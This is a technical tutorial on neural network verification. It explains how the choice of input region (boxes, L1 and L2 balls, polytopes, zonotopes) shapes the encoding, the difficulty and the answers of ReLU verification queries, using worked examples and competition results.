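# How the shape of the input region determines the arithmetic of a neural network verification query

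## The parts of a verification query and where the input region enters

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as intended on every input in some set. Testing covers only finitely many inputs, but the sets that matter usually contain infinitely many, such as every image within a small distance of a given photograph or every encounter in which another aircraft is directly ahead. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that none of 42 prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft ever advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead.

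*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) writes such a statement as the implication that if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. X is the input region, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) calls the precondition. Y is the set of acceptable outputs.

Verifiers usually check the implication by searching for a counterexample. They negate the desired property to get the unsafe condition, and the verification query is whether any input in the region produces an output that meets this condition. If one does, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample. If none does, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds on the whole region. The annual competition for these tools follows the same convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International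 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each specification defines a counterexample, and that a tool proves the property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable.

A tool may also run out of time or give up, leaving the query undecided. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, stress the difference between proving that no counterexample exists and merely failing to find one. The competition's scoring reflects this difference. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

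### What a fixed activation pattern leaves behind

The networks being verified are mostly ReLU networks. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and passes each result z through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A unit is on when z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and off when z is negative, in which case it outputs zero. The weighted sums with their added constants are affine functions (linear functions plus a constant), so the network as a whole can fail to be affine only because units switch between on and off.

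A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to work out by hand:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

In this example, the input region is centred at (0, 0) and contains every input within distance 1 of that point. The output is unsafe if y ≥ 1.5. Which inputs are in the region depends on how we measure distance, and so does the answer to the query.

An activation pattern is a record of which units are on and which are off, and here there are four. With both units on, y = ½x₁ + 1½x₂; with only the first on, y = x₁ + x₂; with only the second on, y = −½(x₁ − x₂); and with both off, y = 0. The conditions for each pattern are also linear. For example, "both on" requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.

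The same thing happens in a deep network, one layer at a time. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the inputs to the second layer are affine functions of the original input x, so the condition that a second-layer unit is on becomes a linear inequality in x. Fixing the second layer's pattern does the same for the third, and so on. Once every layer's pattern is fixed, the network reduces to one affine function plus a list of linear inequalities. If the unsafe condition is also linear, as y ≥ 1.5 is, only the description of the input region can contain products of variables.

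When the region is also linear, each pattern reduces the query to a linear program, which is a set of linear inequalities, perhaps with a linear function to minimise over them. Each program can be solved in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from how many there may be. For a network with n ReLUs, a solver may have to check as many as 2ⁿ patterns, and Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete.

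This setting is called linear real arithmetic. Its formulas are Boolean combinations of linear equations and inequalities over real variables, so a variable can be multiplied by a constant but not by another variable. The reals are an idealisation, since deployed networks run in floating point. The current version of the standard query format, described in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), lets users declare variables real and so explicitly accept the mismatch. Queries outside the linear theory can be much harder to solve. Albarghouthi notes that deciding formulas of linear real arithmetic is NP-complete, whereas the best known algorithms for general polynomial inequalities take doubly exponential time in the worst case. A round region needs only one quadratic constraint, which is much milder than the general case, but a purely linear solver still can't accept the query.

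### Which regions stay linear

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, state which queries can be expressed as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints and a linear objective in which some variables must be integers. The network must consist of piecewise-linear layers, which covers ReLU, max-pooling, convolution and the shortcut connections of residual networks. The output property must be a conjunction or disjunction of linear properties. The input region must be a union of polyhedra, which are sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities.

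Because the rule allows a union of polyhedra, the region need not be convex or even connected, although the solver then also has to choose a piece. The rule also allows intersections. For example, an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 should stay in that range after any perturbation, and adding those limits to a polyhedron gives another polyhedron. Tjeng and colleagues point out that their verifier could also handle other perturbations, such as convolutions applied to the original image, as long as the perturbed images form a union of polytopes (bounded polyhedra). A disc does not qualify because its edge is curved, so no finite collection of straight-edged pieces fills it exactly.

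Most published queries use a region of the form "everything within distance ε of a centre x₀", and three distances dominate. For a change d = x − x₀:

- the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate, max |dᵢ|;
- the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |d₁| + |d₂| + …;
- the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, √(d₁² + d₂² + …).

The ball of radius 1 has a different shape under each norm. In the plane, the L-infinity ball is a square with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The L1 ball is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The L2 ball is a disc that touches the diamond at its corners and the square at the middle of each side. In three dimensions, the square, diamond and disc become a cube, an octahedron and a solid sphere. Every coordinate can change by the full radius at once in the L-infinity ball, but in the L1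 ball the absolute changes can add up to at most the radius. Liu and colleagues observe that the L-infinity and L1 norms are common in verification because they lead to linear constraints.

### The minimum of a linear function over a ball

One formula covers all three shapes. The smallest value of the affine function a·x + b over the ball of radius ε around x₀ is

a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖q

where the ball uses the Lp norm and q is the partner of p under 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is the dual norm. L-infinity and L1 are each other's duals, and L2 is its own. For the maximum, change the minus sign to a plus.

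Let x = x₀ + εu with u in the unit ball. By Hölder's inequality, a·u is at least −‖a‖q, and some u in the ball reaches that value, so a·x can fall at most ε‖a‖q below a·x₀. In a box, the worst input moves every coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its coefficient, so the drop is ε times the sum of the |aᵢ|, which is the L1 norm of a. In an L1 ball, the worst input moves only the coordinate with the largest |aᵢ|, by the full ε, so the drop is ε times that |aᵢ|. In an L2 ball, the worst input moves directly against a, so the drop is ε times the length of a.

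The formula extends to regions that are wider in some directions than in others. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives the version for a box with a separate radius εᵢ for each coordinate, where the loss is the sum of |aᵢ|εᵢ. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats an ellipsoid the same way, multiplying each coefficient by the length of the matching semiaxis before taking the dual norm.

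We can use the formula to answer the query for the two-input network on all three balls. The second term of y can only lower it, so y is at most ReLU(x₁ + x₂). That term is zero on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and each ball contains a point of the diagonal where x₁ + x₂ reaches its maximum over the ball. The largest y is therefore the largest x₁ + x₂, which is the dual norm of (1, 1).

| Region, radius 1 | Dual norm of (1, 1) | Largest y | Where | Query "y ≥ 1.5" |
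|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity ball (box) | L1 norm: 1 + 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | satisfiable |
| L2 ball | L2 norm: √(1 + 1) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) | unsatisfiable |
| L1 ball | L-infinity norm: max(1, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | unsatisfiable |

The same network, with the same centre, radius and unsafe condition, fails on the box and passes on the other two regions, so a claim that a network is "safe up to radius 1" has no definite meaning without a norm.

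### How solvers take the region in

Three families of solver matter here, and the region reaches each of them by a different door.

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) decides logical formulas whose basic statements belong to some theory, such as linear real arithmetic. In the standard loop, as Albarghouthi describes it, the solver first ignores the arithmetic, treats every inequality as a true-or-false variable, and finds a combination of truth values that satisfies the logic. A theory solver then checks whether the corresponding inequalities can hold together. If they can't, the solver rules out that combination and tries again. The input region enters as one more set of inequalities on the input variables, so it must use arithmetic that the theory solver can handle. Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs with ReLU constraints,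 and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repeated attempts to repair it. On the aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, splitting about a tenth of them was often enough to settle all the others.

MILP solvers handle the on-or-off choice with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If a unit's input z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, Tjeng and colleagues encode its output r by four inequalities: r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ uδ and r ≤ z − l(1 − δ). Setting δ = 1 forces r = z, and δ = 0 forces r = 0. The input region enters this encoding directly as constraints on x and indirectly through l and u, which depend on how far the inputs can move. For the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂) above, l and u are ±2 over the box, ±√2 over the L2 ball and ±1 over the L1 ball.

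A unit needs no δ when the limits show that it is always on or always off. Tjeng and colleagues found that in a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, on average only about 121 could still switch within an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1. When they instead computed the limits over all valid images and imposed the ball only afterwards, the mean solve time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. The query was the same in both runs, so the speedup came entirely from using the ball to compute the limits.

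Branch and bound, the third approach, computes a guaranteed lower bound on the quantity that must stay positive. If the bound is positive, the property is proved. Otherwise, the method splits the problem in two, either by cutting the input region or by fixing a ReLU on in one half and off in the other, and bounds each half. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and another early SMT-based method are special cases of this scheme.

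The bounds often come from bound propagation, which passes linear bounds through the layers until a single affine function of the input bounds the output everywhere in the region. The dual-norm formula then turns that function into a numerical bound. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) uses this step to certify the margin between two classes. In the small network, if x₁ + x₂ ranges from −u to u, the graph of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) lies on or below the line ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½u. Dropping the subtracted term can only raise y, so y ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½u. The largest value of the right-hand side over the region is u, which is 2 for the box, √2 for the L2 ball and 1 for the L1 ball. For the L2 and L1 balls, this bound proves safety without any splits. For the box, the bound is inconclusive, and the point (1, 1) is needed to decide the query.

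Current tools combine these methods. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, runs bound propagation on graphics processors inside branch and bound, and switches to a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks. Tjeng and colleagues call a verifier complete if, given enough time, it gives a definite answer to every query. Bounding alone is not complete, because a loose bound can leave a true property unproved. Its advantage is that it works almost the same way for all three norms, since changing the ball changes only which norm of a the tool computes. An exact encoding, by contrast, must include the region's constraints in the problem given to the solver.

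## Writing the region as a box

A box gives every input its own lower and upper bound, lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, with no condition linking one input to another. The sides may differ in length, which suits inputs in different units, such as the distances, angles and speeds that the collision-avoidance networks receive. Setting lᵢ = uᵢ holds an input fixed. Ladner and colleagues describe an image benchmark in the 2026 competition in which some queries vary a single pixel and others vary all 150,528 input values.

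### From a centre and a radius to bounds

The most common box is the L-infinity ball of radius ε around an input x₀. Writing it takes three steps:

1. Express the centre and the radius in the same units, and set lᵢ = x₀ᵢ − ε and uᵢ = x₀ᵢ + ε.
2. Intersect the result with the valid range. For pixels between 0 and 1, replace any negative lᵢ by 0 and any uᵢ above 1 by 1. The region is still a box.
3. If the network expects normalised inputs, normalise both bounds. For a network that receives (x − μ)/σ, where μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation, the bounds become (lᵢ − μ)/σ and (uᵢ − μ)/σ.

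For a pixel with brightness 250 on a scale of 0 to 255 and a radius of 8 levels, the bounds on the 0-to-1 scale are 242/255 ≈ 0.949 and 258/255 ≈ 1.012. Clipping lowers the upper bound to 1. If the network was trained with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, normalising then gives bounds of 1.796 and 2.

Normalisation divides the radius by σ. The mean doesn't affect the radius because it cancels when we subtract one bound from the other. Colour images often have a different σ for each channel, which turns a cube in pixel space into a box with unequal sides. We can also add the normalisation to the network as a first affine layer and write the box in raw pixel values. This gives an equivalent query with bounds that are easier to read.

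### Mistakes that change the region

Several easy mistakes produce a different box, often without any error message. For the pixel above, they give these bounds:

| Mistake | Normalised bounds | Brightness levels covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.796 to 2.000 | 242 to 255 |
| No clipping | 1.796 to 2.047 | 242 to 258 |
| Radius entered as 8 on the 0-to-1 scale | −2.000 to 2.000 | 0 to 255 |
| Radius not divided by σ | 1.890 to 1.953 | 248 to 252 |
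| Clipping to [0, 1] after normalising | 1.796 to 1.000 | none |

Forgetting to clip the box to the valid pixel range makes the region too large. An unsatisfiable answer still rules out counterexamples in the intended region, but a reported counterexample may not be a valid image, because it can include a pixel with brightness 258 when the maximum is 255. Using a radius of 8 on the 0-to-1 scale makes the region so large that it contains every valid image, so verification fails for any classifier that doesn't give them all the same label.

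Leaving the radius undivided is more dangerous, because it makes proofs easier. The solver correctly answers a query about a radius of 2 levels, but the user believes the radius was 8. Clipping after normalising is worse still. The lower bound is then 1.796 and the upper bound is 1, so the region is empty and every query over it is unsatisfiable for any network.

Published benchmarks don't all use the same units. The traffic-sign benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe has radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, which make sense only on the 0-to-255 scale. Other image benchmarks in the same competition use 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255. Using 8/255 on the 0-to-255 scale would let each pixel value change by only about 0.03 of a brightness level, so the region would contain no 8-bit image except the original. Converting the final bounds back to brightness levels, as in the last column of the table, reveals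 all of these mistakes.

### Why independent inputs help

A box in n dimensions needs only 2n inequalities, although it has 2ⁿ corners. For a 28-by-28 digit image, that means 1,568 inequalities and about 10²³⁶ corners. As the dual-norm formula showed, finding the corner where a linear function is smallest takes no search. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula that multiplies each positive coefficient by the input's lower bound and each negative coefficient by its upper bound, then adds the products. This version works directly from l and u, so a clipped box needs no special treatment.

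Checking the corners of the box is not enough to decide the query, because a ReLU network can reach its extremes elsewhere. For example, −ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals −|x|, which is −1 at both ends of the interval from −1 to 1 but reaches its maximum of 0 in the middle.

Independence also makes the first layer easy to bound. Interval arithmetic finds the lower limit of a weighted sum by adding the smallest possible values of its terms, and the upper limit by adding the largest. In a box, the terms can reach these extremes together, so interval arithmetic is optimal for the first layer, as Tjeng and colleagues point out. Over the square with corners at (±1, ±1), for example, it gives a range of −2 to 2 for both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the corners attain all four limits. Elsewhere, the range is usually too wide, because the terms may be unable to reach their extremes together.

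Interval arithmetic loses this exactness in later layers because their inputs are no longer independent. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1, it gives an upper bound of 4. The true maximum is 2, because the sum equals 2x₁ when both units are on and neither unit can exceed 2 alone. The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues therefore starts with interval arithmetic and solves slower linear programs only where a tighter bound could still simplify the problem. Using linear programs from the start increased the time spent on bounds from 3.4 to 7.7 seconds per image.

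### Fixing ReLUs with the bounds

Tight bounds remove many of the on-or-off choices. Suppose we centre the two-input network's box at (0.5, 0) and shrink its radius to 0.2. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from 0.1 to 0.9, so both units are always on and y = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ throughout the box. The largest y is 0.65, so no case analysis is needed to show that the query "y ≥ 1.5" is unsatisfiable.

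The same thing happens in larger networks. Tjeng and colleagues took 3.5 seconds per image to check the digit classifier in which only about 121 of 4,804 ReLUs could still switch. A network with the same architecture but different training had 546 ReLUs that could still switch and took 136 seconds. A classifier ten times the size, with 48,064 ReLUs, had only 312 that could still switch and took 46 seconds, so size alone is a poor guide to how hard a query will be.

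For undecided units, the limits l and u become constants in the MILP constraints r ≤ uδ and r ≤ z − l(1 − δ). Solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, and loose constants make this relaxation weaker. If a unit's input z is 0, its true output is 0, but the relaxed problem allows outputs up to 1 when the limits are ±2 and up to 5 when they are ±10. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of their magnitudes, the average total time rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds.

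The full results of their test on the region itself, in which they computed the limits over all valid images instead of the small box around each one, show where the time went:

| Averages per image | Limits over the small box | Limits over all valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Time computing limits | 3.44 s | 1.49 s |
| Time solving | 0.08 s | 56.47 s |
| Total time | 3.52 s | 57.96 s |
| Search nodes | 1.91 | 649.63 |
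| Timeouts | none | 0.47% |

A solver can compute limits over all valid images once and reuse them for every image. The times in the right-hand column exclude the 3,593 seconds this computation took, or about 0.36 seconds per image over the 10,000 test images. For each image, reuse saved only about 1.6 seconds on computing the limits but added 56 seconds to solving. These are historical figures from an eight-CPU machine. Current verifiers are much faster, but they still compute bounds over the box in the query.

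### Splitting a box

Cutting one input's interval in two gives two smaller boxes, so a verifier can treat each half exactly as it treated the whole. The running query, whether y can reach 1.5 on the square, shows how this works. As before, y is at most the largest value of ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which we now compute on each piece:

- On the whole square, y ≤ 2, which is inconclusive.
- Cut x₁ at 0. On the left half, y ≤ 1, so we can discard it. On the right half, the limit is still 2.
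- Cut the right half at x₂ = 0. On the lower quarter, y ≤ 1, so we can discard that too. On the upper quarter, the limit is still 2.

The limit on the upper quarter comes from its corner (1, 1), the counterexample we already know, where y = 2. The unsafe inputs all lie in this quarter and fill about 2.6 percent of the square.

Because (1, 1) lies on the boundary, a small rounding error could push it outside the region. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition required a counterexample's input to satisfy the stated bounds with no tolerance. A tolerance would enlarge the box and could make an unsatisfiable query satisfiable.

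A simple rule is to cut the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. But cutting each of n input intervals once gives 2ⁿ pieces, which is 32 for the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network and too many to process for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image. Verifiers therefore often split on ReLUs instead when the network is large. PyRAT, for example, can split inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

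Splitting on a ReLU adds a slanted inequality such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so the remaining region is generally no longer a box. *Clip-and-Verify* replaces that region with the smallest box that contains it. For a single inequality, finding that box takes one pass over the inputs and no linear program.

The method can also use inequalities from the output bound. In the running example, bound propagation gives y ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 on the square, so any counterexample must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be at least 0, which leaves only the upper right quarter of the square. There the first unit is always on, so y ≤ x₁ + x₂, and a counterexample must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. Both inputs must then be at least 0.5, so the box shrinks to a sixteenth of the original square without any splits. *Clip-and-Verify* reduced the number of subproblems by 96 percent in some experiments.

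### What verifiers can solve in 2025 and 2026

Most benchmarks in the annual competition use box regions. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2025, solving 2,575 queries. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94 percent. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second that year with 3,108. The totals for the two years are not directly comparable, because the track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24.

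SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much splitting helps. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then tries bound propagation once without any splits. It solved 1,551 queries, a little under half. On the collision-avoidance networks it solved 92 of 186, whereas three tools with more elaborate methods solved all 186 within about two minutes each. When researchers first posed these queries, some took days to solve and some runs never finished.

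The 2026 results for α,β-CROWN on several box benchmarks show that the number of inputs is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 images | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

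The benchmark designers' choices explain part of this pattern. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that basic bound propagation could verify, so the tool would solve a larger fraction of queries on ordinary test images. The VGGNet-16 set includes queries in which only a few pixels can change.

Ladner and colleagues also give results for full test sets, which avoid this selection. The results cover six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, with 10,000 queries for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN decided 95 percent of the 60,000 queries. The organisers drew a separate benchmark of 60 queries from the hardest of these and some easier ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them in the competition.

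The remaining 5 percent can still matter when comparing networks. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, the standard-width network has a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent, which is the share of test images that the verifier proved to be correctly classified throughout their boxes. A wider version reaches 60.3 percent. The verifier timed out on 6.6 percent of the queries for the standard network and 14.3 percent for the wider one. If the networks were robust on all of these queries, their certified accuracies would be 72.6 and 74.6 percent, so the results don't show which network is more robust.

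## Writing L1 balls and other polytopes with linear constraints

In an L1 ball, unlike a box, a large change to one input leaves less room to change the others. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, with an L1 radius of 1, a single pixel can go from black to white, or all 784 pixels of a digit image can each shift by about a third of a brightness level.

The corners of an L1 ball are easy to list. Each corner differs from the centre c in only one input, which is higher or lower by the radius ε. With n inputs, this gives 2n corners.

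The flat sides, or facets, are much more numerous. The total change |x₁ − c₁| + … + |xₙ − cₙ| is at most ε exactly when

s₁(x₁ − c₁) + … + sₙ(xₙ − cₙ) ≤ ε

for every choice of signs sⱼ = ±1, because the largest of these sums is the one whose signs match the changes. There are 2ⁿ choices, and each gives a facet. The diamond in the plane has four sides and the octahedron has eight faces, but the L1 ball around a 784-pixel image has about 10²³⁶ facets. A box is the reverse, with few facets and many corners. For the L1 ball, listing the facets is hopeless.

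### One extra variable per input

The way around this is to give each input an auxiliary variable dⱼ, which acts as an upper limit on how far that input moves:

- dⱼ ≥ xⱼ − cⱼ, for every input j;
- dⱼ ≥ cⱼ − xⱼ, for every input j;
- d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ ε.

These constraints describe the ball exactly. If x is in the ball, setting each dⱼ to |xⱼ − cⱼ| satisfies them. The first two lines hold because an absolute value is at least as large as both the number and its negative, and the third holds because x is in the ball. Conversely, if x and d satisfy all the constraints, then each |xⱼ − cⱼ| is at most dⱼ, because it equals either xⱼ − cⱼ or cⱼ − xⱼ. The total change is therefore at most d₁ + … + dₙ, which is at most ε, so x is in the ball.

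So a solver can search for x and d together. If it finds a pair that also meets the unsafe condition, x is a counterexample and we can ignore d. If no such pair exists, the ball contains no counterexample.

The encoding has 2n + 1 inequalities and n new variables, or 1,569 and 784 for the digit image. The inequalities define a polytope in 2n dimensions, and the L1 ball is its projection onto the x coordinates. A projection can have far more facets than the original polytope.

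The new variables are all continuous, so the encoding adds no on-or-off choices to the query. Tjeng and colleagues use the same variables to find the misclassified input closest to an image in L1 distance by minimising the sum of the dⱼ. This makes each dⱼ equal the true absolute change. In a query over a ball, the dⱼ can exceed the true absolute changes, but the proof shows that this is harmless.

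This slack would matter if the region required a minimum distance from c. A solver could then satisfy d₁ + … + dₙ ≥ ε by choosing large values for d while leaving x at c. The set of inputs at least ε away from c isn't convex, so describing it exactly requires a choice between cases.

As with boxes, we add 0 ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1 for each pixel to keep it valid, and we account for normalisation. If the network expects normalised inputs and we write the region in those units, the last constraint becomes σ₁d₁ + … + σₙdₙ ≤ ε, where σⱼ is the standard deviation used to normalise input j. A black pixel can only get brighter, so its absolute change is xⱼ and we can leave out its auxiliary variable. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so this makes the encoding considerably smaller.

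In the running example, with the L1 ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), three of the constraints settle the query. Adding x₁ ≤ d₁, x₂ ≤ d₂ and d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Since y is at most ReLU(x₁ + x₂), it can't exceed 1, and the query "y ≥ 1.5" is unsatisfiable. A solver that goes through the activation patterns reaches the same answer with four linear programs:

| Units on | Output y | Largest y in the ball |
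|---|---|---|
| Both | ½x₁ + 1½x₂ | 1, at (0.5, 0.5) |
| First only | x₁ + x₂ | 1, at (0, 1) among other points |
| Second only | −½(x₁ − x₂) | 0, at (0, 0) |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Each program must include the inequalities for its activation pattern. Without them, the formula in the first row would reach 1.5 at (0, 1), and the solver would report a counterexample. The second unit is off at that point, so the network's real output is 1.

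### How Reluplex came to handle L1 distances

The early study *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the choice of encoding can matter. It used Reluplex to find the smallest change that makes a digit classifier give a chosen wrong label. Reluplex checked whether such a change exists within a distance δ, and the check was repeated with larger or smaller δ until the minimum was located to within 0.001.

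The Reluplex prototype accepted only ReLU networks and L-infinity distances. To add L1 distances without changing its code, the researchers wrote each absolute value as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x. For x = 3, this gives 6 − 3 = 3, and for x = −3, it gives 0 + 3 = 3. The formula is exact, but it adds one ReLU per pixel, or 784 in all, to a classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. The auxiliary variables dⱼ would have described the same ball without adding any ReLUs.

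For each network and distance, the researchers tried to turn ten images into each of the nine wrong digits. These are the numbers of searches that finished:

| Network | L-infinity | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Trained on adversarial examples | 81 of 90 | 64 of 90 |

The extra ReLUs are only part of the explanation. Carlini and colleagues point out that the L1 searches also started from larger distances and so needed more queries. For the ordinary network, six searches finished, which they considered too few to judge the quality of the attack they were evaluating.

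That attack was originally designed for L2 distance, but the study covers only L-infinity and L1. Reluplex could not have handled an L2 ball exactly, because a finite set of linear constraints and ReLUs cannot describe a curved boundary.

The choice of solver has also influenced which norm is used for binarized networks, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden units have only two possible outputs. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) cites several methods that translate these queries into purely logical formulas, all for L-infinity regions. The paper instead uses integer programming, partly because it makes the norm easy to change. It focuses on L1 regions, but switching to L-infinity keeps the constraints linear, while switching to L2 gives a convex quadratic constraint.

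### Three ways to describe a polytope

Many real restrictions on inputs are linear inequalities that involve two or more inputs. A day's minimum temperature can't exceed its maximum. The total load on a power line may be limited by its capacity, and the difference between two successive sensor readings may be limited to a fixed amount. A box bounds each input separately, so it can't express these restrictions. If the minimum and maximum temperature each range from 0 to 30 degrees, the minimum exceeds the maximum in half of the box, and a solver may return one of those impossible points as a counterexample.

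Inequalities are one of three common ways to describe a polytope. We can also list its corners v₁, …, vₘ and take all their weighted averages, which suits a region made of blends of a few reference images. The remaining option is to stretch and shear a box. The result is a zonotope, which consists of the points c + z₁g₁ + … + zₘgₘ, where each zₖ ranges from −1 to 1 and the vectors gₖ are fixed. Solvers can take any of these descriptions directly:

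| Description | Constraints | Smallest value of a·x |
|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | Ax ≤ b | one linear program |
| Corners | x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₘvₘ, with λₖ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₘ = 1 | the smallest a·vₖ |
| Zonotope | x = c + z₁g₁ + … + zₘgₘ, with −1 ≤ zₖ ≤ 1 | a·c minus the sum of the \|a·gₖ\| |

The corner description of an L1 ball leads to another compact encoding. It splits the change in each coordinate into an upward part pⱼ and a downward part mⱼ, so that xⱼ = cⱼ + pⱼ − mⱼ. Both parts must be at least zero, and their sum over all coordinates must be at most ε.

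Zonotopes are useful when several inputs share a source of error. Suppose two thermometers in a room at 20 degrees share a drift of up to 2 degrees, and each has its own error of up to 0.5 degrees. The readings are then

x₁ = 20 + 2z₀ + 0.5z₁ and x₂ = 20 + 2z₀ + 0.5z₂.

Each reading ranges from 17.5 to 22.5, but the two never differ by more than 1 degree, so the possible pairs form a hexagon in the plane. If a neuron computes x₁ − x₂, interval arithmetic on the readings gives a range of ±5. Substituting the formulas first cancels the shared drift and leaves 0.5z₁ − 0.5z₂, whose range is ±1. The z variables are independent, so interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer again. The substitution is equivalent to adding a linear layer in front of the network, so it also works with tools that accept only boxes.

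Converting one description of a polytope into another can make it far larger. With 784 inputs, a box has 1,568 inequalities but about 10²³⁶ corners, and an L1 ball has 1,568 corners but about 10²³⁶ facets. A zonotope in five dimensions built from 20 vectors can have as many as 10,072 corners and 9,690 facets. Some conversions are impossible. For example, an octahedron can't be written as a zonotope, because every face of a zonotope is symmetric about its own centre and a triangle isn't. It is usually best to give the solver the description already at hand and use auxiliary variables to encode it.

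### What it costs to link the inputs

Constraints that link the inputs make bounds harder to compute. Interval arithmetic, which is exact for the first layer over a box, is still sound over other polytopes but usually too loose. In an L1 ball of radius ε, each input can move by up to ε in either direction, so interval arithmetic bounds the change in the sum of 784 inputs by 784ε, although the true limit is ε.

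In general, finding the range of each input requires solving up to 2n linear programs, one to minimise and one to maximise each xᵢ over the polytope. Treating the inequalities one at a time takes less computation but can miss bounds that follow only from combining them. For example, let x₁ and x₂ lie between −5 and 5, with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. Either inequality alone allows x₁ = 5. Adding them gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, so x₁ can't exceed 1. Maximising x₁ with a linear program finds this limit.

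Even the exact range of each input may not be enough to decide the query. In the running example, adding the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.4 to the square with corners at (±1, ±1) removes 4.5 percent of the square, including every unsafe input. Since y is at most ReLU(x₁ + x₂), it is now at most 1.4, and the query "y ≥ 1.5" is unsatisfiable. But both inputs still range from −1 to 1, because (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) remain in the region. A verifier that keeps only these ranges therefore analyzes the full square and finds the spurious counterexample (1, 1).

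To use the extra constraint, the verifier has to bound the weighted sums directly. For a general polytope, this takes two linear programs per first-layer neuron, or 100 for a collision-avoidance network with 50 neurons in that layer. These programs are small because they involve only the inputs and the region's constraints. For an L1 ball, the dual-norm formula gives the bounds without linear programs.

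For later layers, the verifier can optimise the linear functions from bound propagation over the polytope. It can also tighten bounds with linear programs, as Tjeng and colleagues do. These programs can include the region's constraints directly, which preserves the relationships between inputs.

#### A box with extra inequalities

When the region is a box with one extra inequality, *Clip-and-Verify* finds the exact range of a linear function without a linear-programming solver. In the running example, we want the largest value of x₁ + x₂ on the square, subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.4. Choose a number β ≥ 0 and maximise

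x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂ − 1.4)

over the whole square. Wherever the constraint holds, the expression in brackets is zero or negative, so subtracting β times that expression can't lower the total. The maximum is therefore a valid upper bound for every β. Here it equals 2|1 − β| + 1.4β, which is 2 for β = 0, 1.7 for β = 0.5 and 1.4 for β = 1. Larger values of β make it rise again, so the best bound is 1.4.

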